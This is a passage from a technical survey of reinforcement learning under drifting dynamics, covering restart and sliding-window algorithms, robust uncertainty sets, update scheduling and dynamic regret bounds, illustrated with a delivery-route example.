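blocks. For 10 states, 5 actions, a budget of 8 and a million steps, this gives about 109 blocks of some 9,200 steps each. The simpler version has an extra factor of $H^{-2/3}$ in the number of blocks. With $H = 10$ it would use only about 23 blocks of 43,000 steps, and its regret bound grows as $H^{5/3}$ instead of $H$.

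A million steps is far too few for the theorem that gives the 109 blocks. The elaborate version fixes a state's reference value only after a large constant times $SAH^6$ visits, and for $H = 10$, $SAH^6$ alone is 50 million. The regret formula gives about 740,000 before constants and logarithms, while the total reward is at most a million.

Unlike the budget defined earlier, the budget in these formulas compares the same step of consecutive episodes and adds the changes over all $H$ steps. If the shortcut drops from 0.9 to 0.3 between two episodes of ten steps, the change uses 12 units of this budget, instead of 1.2 under the earlier definition. But the kernel may vary in any way within an episode, as long as the pattern is similar from one episode to the next. Mao and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells a series of phone models. Each model's life is one episode, and demand may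 rise and fall during it. The budget measures only how much the demand pattern differs between successive models.

One test of RestartQ-UCB used a "combination lock", an environment where the agent reaches a large reward only after a long sequence of correct actions. When the environment changed abruptly, RestartQ-UCB collected 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts, and 2.52 times as much as an algorithm that restarted but explored by occasionally acting at random. So restarting helps, but the agent also has to explore systematically afterwards. Choosing the number of blocks still requires knowing the total variation budget. A further version, Double-Restart Q-UCB, tries to remove this requirement.

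### Restarts with linear function approximation

Tables of Q-values are impractical when there are many states. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020) used restarts in linear MDPs, where $d$ known features determine the rewards and the kernel, in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB-Restart, fits much the same regression as Touati and Vincent's OPT-WLSVI. OPT-WLSVI gradually reduces the weight of old episodes, whereas LSVI-UCB-Restart gives every episode in the current block full weight and drops all earlier ones.

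Here it matters a great deal whether the user can say how much drift each block will contain. For blocks of $W$ steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bounds are as follows:

| | User knows the drift in each block | User knows only the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of relearning | $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\,T/\sqrt W$ | $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\,T/\sqrt W$ |
| Cost of drift | $dH\,BW$ | $\sqrt{dH}\,BW^{3/2}$ |
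| Regret at the best $W$ | $B^{1/3}d^{4/3}H^{4/3}T^{2/3}$ | $B^{1/4}d^{5/4}H^{5/4}T^{3/4}$ |

In these bounds $B$ measures movement in the parameters of the linear model, not the L1 distance between rows.

The difference arises because, as Touati and Vincent's counterexample shows, regression over drifting data can magnify the drift, here by a factor of up to order $\sqrt W$. If the user knows a block's drift, the algorithm can enlarge its exploration bonus to cover this error. The bonus shrinks for features with plenty of data, which keeps the total regret proportional to $W$. Without that knowledge, the estimates may be too low by the full magnified amount on every step, and the regret grows as $W^{3/2}$. RestartQ-UCB avoids this magnification because it averages each action's own data.

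If the learner never restarts, $W$ equals $T$ and the drift term becomes $BT^{3/2}$, up to factors in $d$ and $H$. Over a million steps, a budget of only 0.001 makes that term as large as $T$. Zhou and colleagues conclude that drift this small can cause regret proportional to $T$ if the learner ignores it. However, their calculation is an upper bound, so it shows that the guarantee disappears but doesn't establish that a learner would actually incur that much regret.

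The experiments with LSVI-UCB-Restart used an environment that switched between five combination locks, either abruptly every 100 episodes or gradually over each 100 episodes. The algorithm collected the most reward in both cases, and its lead was larger when the changes were abrupt. After an abrupt change, an optimistic learner with plenty of data may never try the action that has become the best. Under gradual drift, the learners without restarts did well at first, while the environment was still close to its starting point. The experiments used exploration bonuses far smaller than the theory requires.

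*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond linear models and uses a sliding window instead of restarts. Its bound depends less on $d$ and $H$ than that of LSVI-UCB-Restart, but slightly more on the variation budget. Its confidence regions again use the drift within each window as an input.

### Keeping part of what the agent has learned

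A scheduled restart can discard a good policy. If the shortcut drops once in a million steps, almost every restart makes the agent relearn something that hasn't changed. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) proposed three ways to reduce this unnecessary relearning in RestartQ-UCB and similar algorithms.

A *partial* restart keeps the learned Q-values and raises each one by the largest change the drift could have caused. That amount is at most

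$$B_r + \tfrac12\,B_p\,Q_{\max},$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest optimal value at any later step. The half appears because $B_p$ counts L1 distance. Suppose episodes have five steps, an action has a learned value of 1.5 at the first step, $Q_{\max}$ is 2, and the kernel has moved by at most 0.6. A partial restart raises the value to 2.1, whereas a full restart would set it to 5. The agent therefore wastes less time on actions that could not have become good. With a kernel budget of 4, the allowance would be 4 and the new value at least as high as after a full restart, so the method helps only if the user can supply a tight budget.

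An *adaptive* restart happens when the agent's rewards suggest that relearning would pay off. The algorithm measures how many episodes the agent needed to settle on a policy at the start of the run, and uses that number as the length of a window. It then tracks the total reward in the first window, $r_L$, in the current window, $r_C$, and in the best window so far, $r_B$. With $n$ windows left in the run, it restarts if

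$$n\,r_C < r_L + (n-1)\,r_B.$$

The left side is the agent's expected reward if it carries on. The right side is its reward if it restarts, assuming it spends one window relearning and then does as well as it ever has. If the agent earned 20 per window while learning and 80 at its best, and now earns 70, restarting earns more reward only if more than six windows remain.

The rule assumes that the agent can earn its old best reward again. After a permanent loss, such as the shortcut's drop to 0.3, relearning cannot restore that reward, so the rule could keep triggering restarts if $r_B$ keeps its old value. The rule can also miss improvements. An agent on the safe route earns the same whether or not the shortcut has recovered, so its rewards never trigger a restart. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that the rule cannot detect a change that leaves the agent's reward unchanged, and suggest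 combining it with occasional scheduled restarts.

A *selective* restart changes only some Q-values. When the latest estimate for a state and action differs from the previous one, the algorithm traces the path that led there and adjusts the values along it, using a heuristic formula that depends on the drift allowance.

The tests ran each algorithm five times in small environments with five actions and five steps per episode. Partial and adaptive restarts together cut the dynamic regret of RestartQ-UCB by 74% in randomly generated MDPs and by 45% in a combination lock with abrupt changes. Selective restarts cut it by 91% in that lock, but not all of this gain comes from the restarts, because the selective version also used a different, faster learning algorithm, RandomizedQ. The selective version also began to drift away from the optimal policy after several thousand episodes.

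Nonaka and colleagues found that RestartQ-UCB worked best with its exploration bonus set to zero, which invalidates its regret bound. The high starting values then provide all the exploration, so how far a restart raises them matters especially. None of the three methods has a regret guarantee of its own.

### Why old data make a model overconfident

If new data keep arriving, they may eventually outweigh the old. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, explain what goes wrong in the meantime. They model a machine's dynamics with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the next state for every state and action, with a standard deviation for each prediction.

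The standard deviation depends on where the data lie and how many there are, but not on how old they are or how consistent the outcomes are. Every additional observation therefore reduces the model's estimated uncertainty, even if the dynamics have since changed. The delivery agent's average over all its trips has the same flaw. A hundred trips after the drop to 0.3, the average is still 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.016, so the true probability is about 30 standard errors away.

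Such an error is especially harmful to an optimistic learner, which relies on its uncertainty to decide where to explore.

For fixed dynamics, a standard result states that the prediction error is at most a multiple $\beta$ of the standard deviation $\sigma$. Iten and colleagues extend it to drift by adding a second term:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \beta\sigma + \xi \times (\text{drift since the oldest data}).$$

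The factor $\xi$ grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of episodes in the data, so it magnifies the drift, as in the linear regression above. A restart or a sliding window limits this second term.

They then bound the dynamic regret over $N$ episodes, for an optimistic learner that empties its memory every $L$ episodes, by an amount of order

$$N\sqrt{g^3/L} + g\,L^{3/2}P.$$

Here $P$ is the variation budget, and $g$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn from $L$ episodes. The same bound holds for a window of $L$ episodes. Restarting about every $\sqrt N$ episodes gives regret of order $(1+P)N^{3/4}$, apart from factors of $g$. The exponent matches the one for linear MDPs with unknown drift in each block, but this result applies to machines with continuous states and nonlinear dynamics.

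Gaussian processes are slow with large datasets, so most of the experiments used neural networks. The networks also had "soft" restarts, which moved their weights a fifth of the way towards new random values at fixed intervals. In simulated robots whose motors gradually weakened, restarts and sliding windows both led to much lower regret than keeping all the data. Iten and colleagues also tested restarts on a radio-controlled car that had to turn and park. At full throttle the best manoeuvre was a skid, but from episode 14 onwards the researchers gradually reduced the maximum throttle. After 30 episodes, the car with restarts could still park, unlike the car that kept all its data. The researchers tuned the restart interval by hand. All the drift was gradual, apart from one sudden change in a simulated pendulum.

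### Is it quicker to update the old solution?

*The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) shows that updating an old solution after an MDP changes can take almost as long as solving it again, even when the planner knows exactly what changed. In the paper's problem, the planner knows the whole MDP and has already solved it. Each change is the smallest possible, moving some probability from one next state to another in a single row. The planner has to keep an approximate value for the starting state up to date through a long series of these changes.

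They prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do this in an average time much below $SAH$ per change. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps per episode, $SAH$ is a billion, so accounting for one altered row takes on the order of a billion operations. The bound holds even if the planner only has to distinguish an optimal value of at least $H/4$ from one of at most $H/100$. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that, roughly, no method for the logic problem of satisfiability is much faster than trying every combination.

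The proof encodes a search problem as an MDP. Given two large collections of small sets, the problem is to decide whether some set $C$ from one collection lies inside some set $B$ from the other. Under the hypothesis, this takes time close to the square of the number of sets. In the MDP, each action corresponds to a set $B$ and leads to a random element of $B$, which leads to a reward if it belongs to the current $C$. The optimal value is therefore high when some $B$ contains $C$, and low when every overlap is tiny. Replacing $C$ with the next candidate takes only a few small changes to the MDP, so an algorithm that handled each change quickly would solve the search problem faster than is possible under the hypothesis.

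Adding a new action is much easier to handle than changing an existing one. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm that keeps the value accurate to within $\varepsilon$ in an average time of about $H^5/\varepsilon^3$ per new action, regardless of the number of states. A new action can only raise the optimal values, so by ignoring small increases, the algorithm updates each value only a limited number of times. When existing actions change, values can rise and fall indefinitely.

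Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that restarting "may be preferable to updating". Their theorem supports restarting the computation, because in the hard examples each row leads to only a few states, so solving the whole MDP again takes about as long as the update. It doesn't support discarding data, because the planner in the theorem already knows the kernel. An algorithm can recompute its policy without forgetting its observations. SWUCRL2-CW, for example, computes a new policy at the start of each episode but keeps the data in its window.

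The theorem also concerns the worst case. If the shortcut gets worse while the safe route is already the better choice, the optimal policy and its value stay the same. The theorem doesn't cover function approximation, which most large applications use, though Papadimitriou and Peng conjecture that a similar result holds there.

Computing time matters more if the environment keeps drifting while the agent computes. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that has to reach a moving target and needs one second for each policy update. In ten seconds the robot can interact with the environment ten times, with one update after each, or four times, with three updates after each. Interacting more often gives it more data for forecasting where the target is going, but leaves its policy poorly trained. The paper's method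 chooses a training time between these extremes by minimising an upper bound on the dynamic regret, and the best choice depends on how fast the environment changes.

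## Can a pessimistic agent keep its uncertainty set up to date?

A pessimistic agent can build a valid uncertainty set from drifting data if it widens the set as the data get older. But a wide set makes the agent avoid uncertain actions, so it gets no new data about them.

### A set that moves with the data

Risk-Averse Tree-Search widens its set over time, but it starts from an exact model of the present. A learner has to start from an estimate. For each state-action pair, it can accept every row $q$ with

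$$\lVert q - \hat p_t(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1 \;\le\; \text{sampling error} + v\,(t - t_0),$$

where $\hat p_t$ contains the frequencies in the recent data, $v$ is the rate limit and $t_0$ is the time of the oldest observation in the estimate.

Suppose the delivery agent has taken the shortcut on each of its last 400 steps and succeeded 85% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a 95% sampling error of $\sqrt{\ln(40)/800}$, or about 0.068, for the average success probability over those trips, even if the probability varied from trip to trip. If the probability can change by at most 0.0001 per step, drift over 400 steps adds 0.04 to the margin of error. This allowance is a little larger than necessary, because most of the trips are more recent than the oldest one. The uncertainty set then runs from about 0.74 to 0.96.

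An optimistic agent can use the same set. It plans with 0.96 where the pessimist plans with 0.74, and for now both take the shortcut. The confidence regions in Cheung and colleagues' SWUCRL2-CW have this form, with the widening $\eta$ in place of the drift term.

Choosing how much data to use involves the same trade-off as choosing a sliding window. Here about 360 trips would give the narrowest set, and 400 would give one almost as narrow. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) finds the same exponents in *distributionally robust optimisation*, in which a planner guards against a set of probability distributions, without the states and transitions of an MDP. If the distribution can move by $\rho$ per period, the best radius for intermediate drift is of order $\rho^{1/3}$, and the best number of recent observations to use is about $\rho^{-2/3}$. When drift is large, it is best to use only the latest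 observation, and the radius grows in proportion to $\rho$.

The 95% figure applies to a single moment, but a guarantee for the whole run requires the set to contain the true kernel at every step. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization over Time* (Aigner, Bärmann and colleagues, 2023) allows an error probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$ at step $t$, and these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ however long the run is. With $\delta = 0.05$, this raises the sampling error for the 400 trips to 0.15 at step 1,000 and lowers the worst case from 0.74 to 0.66.

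A variation budget is much less useful than a rate limit for building such a set. The agent doesn't see the kernel, so it can't tell how much of the budget nature has used, and nature could have used all of it since the last trip. If the success probability can move by 0.3 in total, the worst case after the 400 trips is 0.48, and the pessimist immediately takes the safe route. The optimist's regret proof can tolerate the few steps on which the set misses the true kernel, but a worst-case guarantee fails on those steps.

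### How pessimism cuts off its own data

Suppose the city closes the shortcut after the 400 trips. The sampling error stays the same, but the drift term grows by 0.0001 per step, so the shortcut's worst case falls to the safe route's 0.6 after about 1,420 steps. If the shortcut reopens before then, the agent goes back to it and collects new data. If it reopens later, the agent never returns, because it gathers no data on the shortcut while taking the safe route, and without new data the worst case can only fall.

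The same thing can happen without a closure. While the agent uses the shortcut, its worst case is the success rate of the last 400 trips minus 0.108, so it leaves once that rate drops below about 0.71. Suppose the shortcut's success probability falls from 0.85 to 0.6 and then climbs back to 0.85, at 0.0001 per step, taking 5,000 steps in all. The shortcut is never worse than the safe route, but the agent almost certainly leaves during the decline and doesn't observe the recovery. Once the shortcut has recovered, the agent loses 0.25 successes per trip, or about 250,000 over a million steps.

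The optimist's best case instead rises as its data ages. If its last 400 shortcut trips had a success rate of 0.45, its best case is about 0.56 and it stops taking the shortcut. Without new trips, the best case rises to 0.6 after about 420 steps, and the optimist tries the shortcut again.

A more far-sighted pessimist would not test the shortcut either, because a test lowers its guarantee and the max-min criterion ignores any possible gain.

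The slide and recovery require a variation budget of only 1.0 in L1 distance, yet the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. A plain max-min learner therefore can't have a dynamic regret bound like the optimistic learner's $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. A max-min learner that adds some exploration might have one, but no one seems to have published a dynamic regret bound for any max-min learner whose uncertainty set tracks drift.

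The closest result under a variation budget is in *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which bounds dynamic regret for a learner that is sensitive to the spread of its possible returns. That spread comes from chance under a single kernel, whereas max-min planning deals with uncertainty about which kernel is right. Risk sensitivity can also increase regret. The paper's lower bound on regret contains the factor $(e^{\beta H/2}-1)/\beta$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the risk attitude and $H$ is the number of steps per episode. With $H = 10$, the factor is about 147 at $\beta = 1$, compared with 5 as $\beta$ approaches zero.

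### Ways to keep the data coming

The simplest remedy is to test the abandoned action from time to time. After 60 consecutive shortcut trips, the radius of the set is about 0.18, so the agent needs 47 successes to bring the worst case above 0.6. A shortcut that has recovered to 0.85 passes this test more than nine times in ten. If it is still at 0.3, the agent loses 18 successes per test on average. With one test every 2,000 steps, it would lose about 9,000 successes over a million steps, far fewer than the 250,000 lost by never returning to a good shortcut. But each test risks the failures that the robust planner was supposed to prevent, so this remedy is unsuitable if one failure is catastrophic.

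The agent can avoid that risk if its data come from elsewhere. Traffic reports or other drivers could tell it about the shortcut while it stays on the safe route. Aigner and colleagues similarly assume that the planner observes a new scenario every round, whatever it decides. Each round, an adversary takes one gradient step towards a worse distribution, and the planner then solves an ordinary optimisation problem against that distribution. They compare the worst-case cost of each decision with the lowest worst-case cost achievable over the uncertainty set at that time. The average gap over $T$ rounds shrinks at a rate of $\log T/\sqrt T$.

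In this regret bound for a pessimistic agent, all the data come from one fixed distribution, and the uncertainty set changes only by shrinking. The bound on the average gap has the general form $\sqrt{h(T)/T}$, where $h(T)$ is an upper bound on the sum, over the run, of the largest distances between distributions in consecutive sets. For shrinking sets, $h(T)$ grows only as $\log^2 T$. A set that tracks drift never shrinks to a point, so $h(T)$ may grow in proportion to $T$, and then the bound stops falling.

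A third remedy is to let data on one action inform the estimates for others. If rain slows both routes, for example, trips on the safe route say something about the shortcut. Sun, Qi and Shen (2025), in *Online MDP with Prototypes Information*, give the agent a short list of complete candidate models, or *prototypes*, one of which is true. An example is breast cancer screening, where a hospital's own data, a national institute's model and an international meta-analysis may each suggest a different schedule. In each episode their algorithm does the following:

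1. In each layer of the problem, find the state-action pair with the most data.
2. Discard every prototype that is too far from the observed frequencies for that pair.
3. Build a rectangular set from the remaining prototypes and follow the best worst-case policy for it.

The agent never needs to explore on purpose, because every episode adds data to some pair in each layer. The regret, measured under the true kernel, grows as the square root of the number of episodes. This bound requires that a prototype close to the truth for one pair can't be far from it for the others in the same layer. In a small grid world, the robust algorithm did better than the standard optimistic algorithm UCBVI in the early episodes. With ten random prototypes, UCBVI was slightly ahead after 2,000 episodes.

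The theorem assumes that the true kernel is fixed, and the algorithm relies on this because it never readmits a prototype it has discarded. If the weather changed and the dynamics switched to a discarded prototype, the set would exclude the true kernel for the rest of the run. Sun and colleagues say that designing efficient robust learners without such structural information is an open problem.

### Online robust learning around a fixed model

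Other results combine pessimism and optimism in one algorithm. In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) consider an agent that trains in one environment and will later work in a slightly different one. The training environment has a fixed, unknown kernel, called the nominal kernel. The user chooses a radius $\sigma$, and the uncertainty set contains every kernel within $\sigma$ of the nominal one. The agent must find the policy with the best worst-case return over this set.

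The radius stays the same however much data the agent collects, because it doesn't represent the agent's ignorance. The agent is uncertain about the centre of the set, and it treats that uncertainty optimistically by adding a bonus to its estimate of each action's worst-case value. The bonus shrinks as data accumulate, so actions the agent has rarely tried still look attractive and it keeps exploring, even though it estimates worst-case values.

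Even so, the agent may lack the data it needs, a problem that Ghosh and colleagues call the *information deficit*. The worst kernel in the set may often lead to states that the agent rarely or never reaches in training. They reduce the problem by measuring distance between kernels with the chi-squared or Kullback–Leibler divergence. Sets of this kind can change the probabilities of transitions that occur in training, but can't add new ones. With the chi-squared divergence, the agent needs on the order of

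$$\frac{H^5(1+\sigma)SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return, and no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee for the Kullback–Leibler divergence is much weaker. It contains a factor of $\exp(2H^2)$, which is already about 66 million for episodes of three steps.

A second paper by the same team, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), extends the approach to problems too large for tables. It makes the condition on new transitions explicit and notes that without it, the number of samples needed can be exponentially large. The condition is a serious restriction under drift, because the approach then covers a bridge that becomes slippery more often but not one that collapses for the first time.

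Both papers measure *robust regret*, the gap between the worst-case return of the agent's policy and the best achievable worst-case return. If the environment drifts after training but stays within $\sigma$ of the nominal kernel, the guarantee still holds. But $\sigma$ must be large enough from the start to cover all future drift, and neither theorem covers a nominal kernel that changes while the agent is learning.

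### Learning how far an adversary can move the model

An agent could also start out optimistic and become pessimistic only where the data show a need for it. *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013) studies an environment in which some state-action pairs have fixed rows and others are adversarial. An adversarial row can change to anything within a given uncertainty set on every visit, and the change can depend on what the agent has done. The agent knows the sets but not which pairs are adversarial.

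They show how an ordinary optimistic learner can fail here. Suppose a cautious action earns 0.18 per step. A second action leads to junction 1, which leads either to a good region that earns 0.25 or to junction 2. Junction 2 leads either to a good region or to a bad one that earns 0.01. A third action goes straight to junction 2. At first both junctions always lead to a good region, and the agent tries the second and third actions equally often. Then, while the agent is using the second action, junction 1 starts leading to junction 2 and, at the same time, junction 2 starts leading to the bad region. The agent's earnings fall to 0.01.

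Once the bad phase has lasted half as long as the good one, each junction has turned out well half the time in the agent's data. The agent therefore values the second action at 0.19 and keeps taking it, though by then the cautious action would have earned more in total. Its estimate treats the junctions as independent, but they failed together. The two-state example that motivates confidence widening involves the same kind of error.

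Their algorithm, OLRM, starts like UCRL2 and treats every pair as fixed. After each step it compares the value of the state it reached with the value it had predicted. If the total shortfall for a pair over $n$ visits exceeds

$$5H\sqrt{nS\log(4SAHt^2/\delta)},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, it treats that pair as adversarial from then on and plans for the worst row in its set. Bad luck alone produces a shortfall of order $\sqrt n$, while lasting harm produces one proportional to $n$, so the check eventually catches lasting harm. If an adversarial pair happens to behave well, the algorithm leaves it alone and the agent collects the extra reward.

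The regret over $T$ steps is of order $SH\sqrt{AT}$, the same order as when no pairs are adversarial. The benchmark is the best worst-case policy for an agent that knows which pairs are adversarial and what the fixed rows are. Lim and colleagues chose it because earlier work had shown that regret against the best stationary policy in hindsight need not vanish when the kernel can change arbitrarily. An agent can therefore have low regret by this measure while missing most of the reward it could have collected by following the changes.

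The agent also has to suffer the damage before it becomes cautious, and this can take a long time. For the delivery agent with ten-step episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, arriving late is only 1 worse than arriving on time, so the shortfall grows by at most about 1 per trip. It can't reach the threshold until the agent has taken the shortcut about 160,000 times from the same state. Once the algorithm has classed a pair as adversarial, it doesn't reverse the decision, so it still treats the shortcut as adversarial after the shortcut recovers.

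In the NeurIPS reviews of *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, two reviewers objected that the agent has to know the uncertainty sets in advance. Lim, Xu and Mannor replied that learning the sets was one of the ultimate goals and that this paper was a first step. Their journal version (2016) adds an algorithm that adapts its level of protection without knowing the true sets. As Xu (2018) explains in the slides *Practicable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the user supplies a family of nested sets for each state-action pair, and whenever the check fails, the algorithm moves to the smallest set that fits the recent shortfall. Regret still grows as $\sqrt T$ if the family is finite, and as $T^{2/3}$ if the sets can grow continuously. Because the sets can only grow, the method suits an adversary whose true uncertainty set is fixed but unknown, but following drift requires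 sets that can also move and shrink.

### When to update

If collecting fresh data takes money or energy, the agent has to decide when to do it. In the example of the closed shortcut, a pessimistic agent that could pay for a survey of the road would have no reason to do so in the first 1,420 steps. Its worst case is still above 0.6 during that time, so it would take the shortcut anyway if it were open. The value of an update depends on both how old the data are and whether the update could change the agent's decision.

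In *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information*, Musavi and Ornik (2026) analyse an agent that observes its state and updates its model only at certain times. The agent knows a limit on how much each transition probability can change per step. It uses all its observations, old and new, to find the sequence of kernels that makes them most likely, subject to that limit. Often several sequences fit equally well, and they form an uncertainty set that the agent can project forward to future steps.

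This is close to the moving set a pessimist would want, but Musavi and Ornik use it optimistically, adding a bonus to the reward wherever the set is wide. A pessimist couldn't simply subtract the bonus instead, because the set contains only the best-fitting kernels and so doesn't account for sampling error. For example, after one successful trip on the shortcut, the best-fitting success probability is 1 and the set has zero width.

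The dynamic regret bound has one part for errors at the updates and another for the intervals between updates. The main term for an interval grows in proportion to its length and the rate of drift. The bound assumes *mixing*, meaning that the agent's starting state matters less over time. It also takes the estimation error at each update as an input, so it doesn't show that the agent will learn an accurate model.

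In *When Should a Robot Replan?*, Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026) use a similar bound to schedule updates for a robot that can make only a few. This version has no exploration bonus and plans with a single estimated kernel. At each step, the robot computes a score from the time remaining and the drift that may have built up since the last update. It updates when the score passes a threshold, or when it has waited so long that it might not use all its updates.

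The schedule was tested on a simulated Mars rover whose wheels slipped more at some times than at others. With two updates in 80 steps, including the one at the start, and a single late burst of drift, its regret was 1.91, compared with 4.93 for evenly spaced updates and 3.87 for a rule that updated once enough drift had accumulated. With six updates and three short bursts, the advantage over even spacing was small, at 0.56 to 0.61. The new rule made fewer of its updates during periods of high drift than the drift-based rules did, yet had lower regret, which supports the idea that an update matters most when it can change a decision. The planner was given the true kernel at each update and the exact drift limits, so the simulations tested the timing of updates but not the learning.

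A small quadrotor flying among dense obstacles reached the goal in 11 of 15 layouts with the schedule, compared with 8 with evenly spaced updates and 10 with the better drift-based rules. Musavi and colleagues warn that their schedule may do no better than evenly spaced updates if the assumed drift limits are too loose or mistimed.

A badly tuned schedule can perform worse than constant re-checking. *ERRAND* (2026) studies when a software agent should re-check facts stored in its memory, a related problem outside MDPs. One schedule in its tests used published estimates of how long facts stay true. When facts changed slowly, this schedule scored 68.3%, compared with 66.0% for constant re-checking. When they changed ten times as fast, it scored 46.7%, compared with 62.5% for constant re-checking.

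## What do dynamic regret bounds promise, and how good can they get?

A dynamic regret bound limits the total loss over a run, for every pattern of drift within the budget. If the bound is of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the average loss per step is of order $(B/T)^{1/3}$. With a fixed budget, this average falls towards zero as the run lengthens, but halving it takes a run eight times as long. A lower bound gives the regret that no algorithm can avoid in the worst case.

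### The known rates

The table below compares upper and lower bounds for learners that know the budget. Its one new setting is the *stochastic shortest path* problem, where each episode lasts until the agent reaches a goal, and the agent tries to get there at the lowest cost. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen and Luo, 2022) was the first paper to study this problem under drift. Since episodes vary in length, the bound uses the number of episodes, $K$. In the bound, $C$ is the highest expected cost of reaching the goal from any state under the best policy, and $\tau$ is the largest expected number of steps the best policy takes to reach the goal from the starting state.

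All entries omit constant and logarithmic factors, and $B$ stands for $B_r + B_p$. They apply when drift adds at least as much regret as the order-$\sqrt T$ regret of learning a fixed environment.

| Setting | Upper bound | Lower bound | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits (Besbes and colleagues) | $(AB)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $(AB)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Total budget |
| Average-reward MDPs (Ortner and colleagues) | $D_{\max}SA^{1/2}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $D_{\max}^{2/3}(SAB)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Drift in each block |
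| Average-reward MDPs (Cheung and colleagues) | $D_{\max}S^{2/3}A^{1/2}B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | As above | Total budget |
| Episodic MDPs (Mao and colleagues) | $H(SAB)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $H^{2/3}(SAB)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Total budget |
| Linear MDPs (Zhou and colleagues) | $(dH)^{4/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $d^{2/3}H^{1/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Features, and drift in each block |
| Linear MDPs (Zhou and colleagues) | $(dH)^{5/4}B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | As above | Features and total budget |
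| Shortest path (Chen and Luo) | $[CSA\tau(B_r + C^2B_p)]^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ | The same | Both budgets, $C$ and $\tau$ |

The definition of $B$ differs between rows. For bandits and average-reward MDPs, $B$ is the sum of changes from one step to the next. For episodic MDPs, it compares each step with the same step of the next episode and sums the changes over all $H$ steps. For linear MDPs, it does the same with the model's parameters, and for shortest-path problems it counts one change per episode.

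In every setting, at least one upper bound has the same powers of $B$ and time as the lower bound, so the remaining gaps depend only on the size of the problem. For episodic MDPs the gap is a factor of $H^{1/3}$, or 2.7 for episodes of 20 steps. Mao and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from a loose lower bound, because their hard examples don't let the kernel vary within an episode. For linear MDPs the gap is a factor of $d^{2/3}H$, or about 93 with ten features and 20 steps. The lower bounds don't show that the slower $T^{3/4}$ rates are necessary.

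For bandits, Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, prove that three ways of forgetting old data (restarts, sliding windows and discounting) all achieve the best possible order of regret. More recent work reaches the same rate. *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (2026) proves a lower bound for a seller who sets prices while demand drifts, and the bound reduces to order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when the seller knows nothing about individual customers. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, can match the best known rate by imitating an algorithm that achieves it. The theorem needs a training set whose size is of order $T^3\log T$, or about 7 billion for runs of 1,000 steps, ignoring constants.

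### Why no algorithm can do better

Besbes and colleagues prove the bandit lower bound by constructing an environment that is hard for every learner. They divide the run into blocks of $L$ steps. In each block, one action, picked at random, has an average payout of $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, and all the others have $\tfrac12$. Because the pick is random, nothing learned in earlier blocks helps the learner find the better action.

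Telling a gap of $\varepsilon$ from noise takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries of each action. If $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{A/L}$, the block is over by the time the learner has found the good action, and it has lost about $\varepsilon L = \sqrt{AL}$. Over $T/L$ blocks the loss is $T\sqrt{A/L}$, so short blocks do the most harm. But each new block uses $\varepsilon$ of the budget, which requires $\varepsilon T/L \le B$. The shortest blocks that satisfy this have length

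$$L = A^{1/3}(T/B)^{2/3},$$

and the total loss is then of order $(AB)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

With two routes whose success probabilities may both drift, a budget of 0.6 in success probability, and a million trips, the blocks are about 17,700 trips long. In each block, the better route's success probability is only 0.011 higher. An agent that knew everything about this scheme except which route is better in each block would still lose about 2,000 successes. The sliding-window formula gave about 16,000 for the same budget.

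The worst case therefore divides the budget among about 56 changes, each almost too small to detect. A single drop of 0.6 uses the same budget but is far easier to detect. Drift that keeps the shortcut's probability between 0.7 and 0.9 doesn't matter, because the safe route is never the better choice. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{AT(N+1)}$, where $N$ is the number of times the best action changes. With two routes, one such change and a million trips, that is about 2,000, however much the probabilities otherwise move.

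The proofs for MDPs replace the bandit in each block with an MDP that is hard to learn. Zhou and colleagues use one with three states. From the starting state, the agent moves either to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every remaining step or to one that gives no reward, and it stays there until the episode ends. Each action is a string of plus and minus signs, and the chance of reaching the rewarding state rises slightly with every sign that matches a hidden string. The agent has to learn the hidden string from these small differences in probability, and the string changes with each new block.

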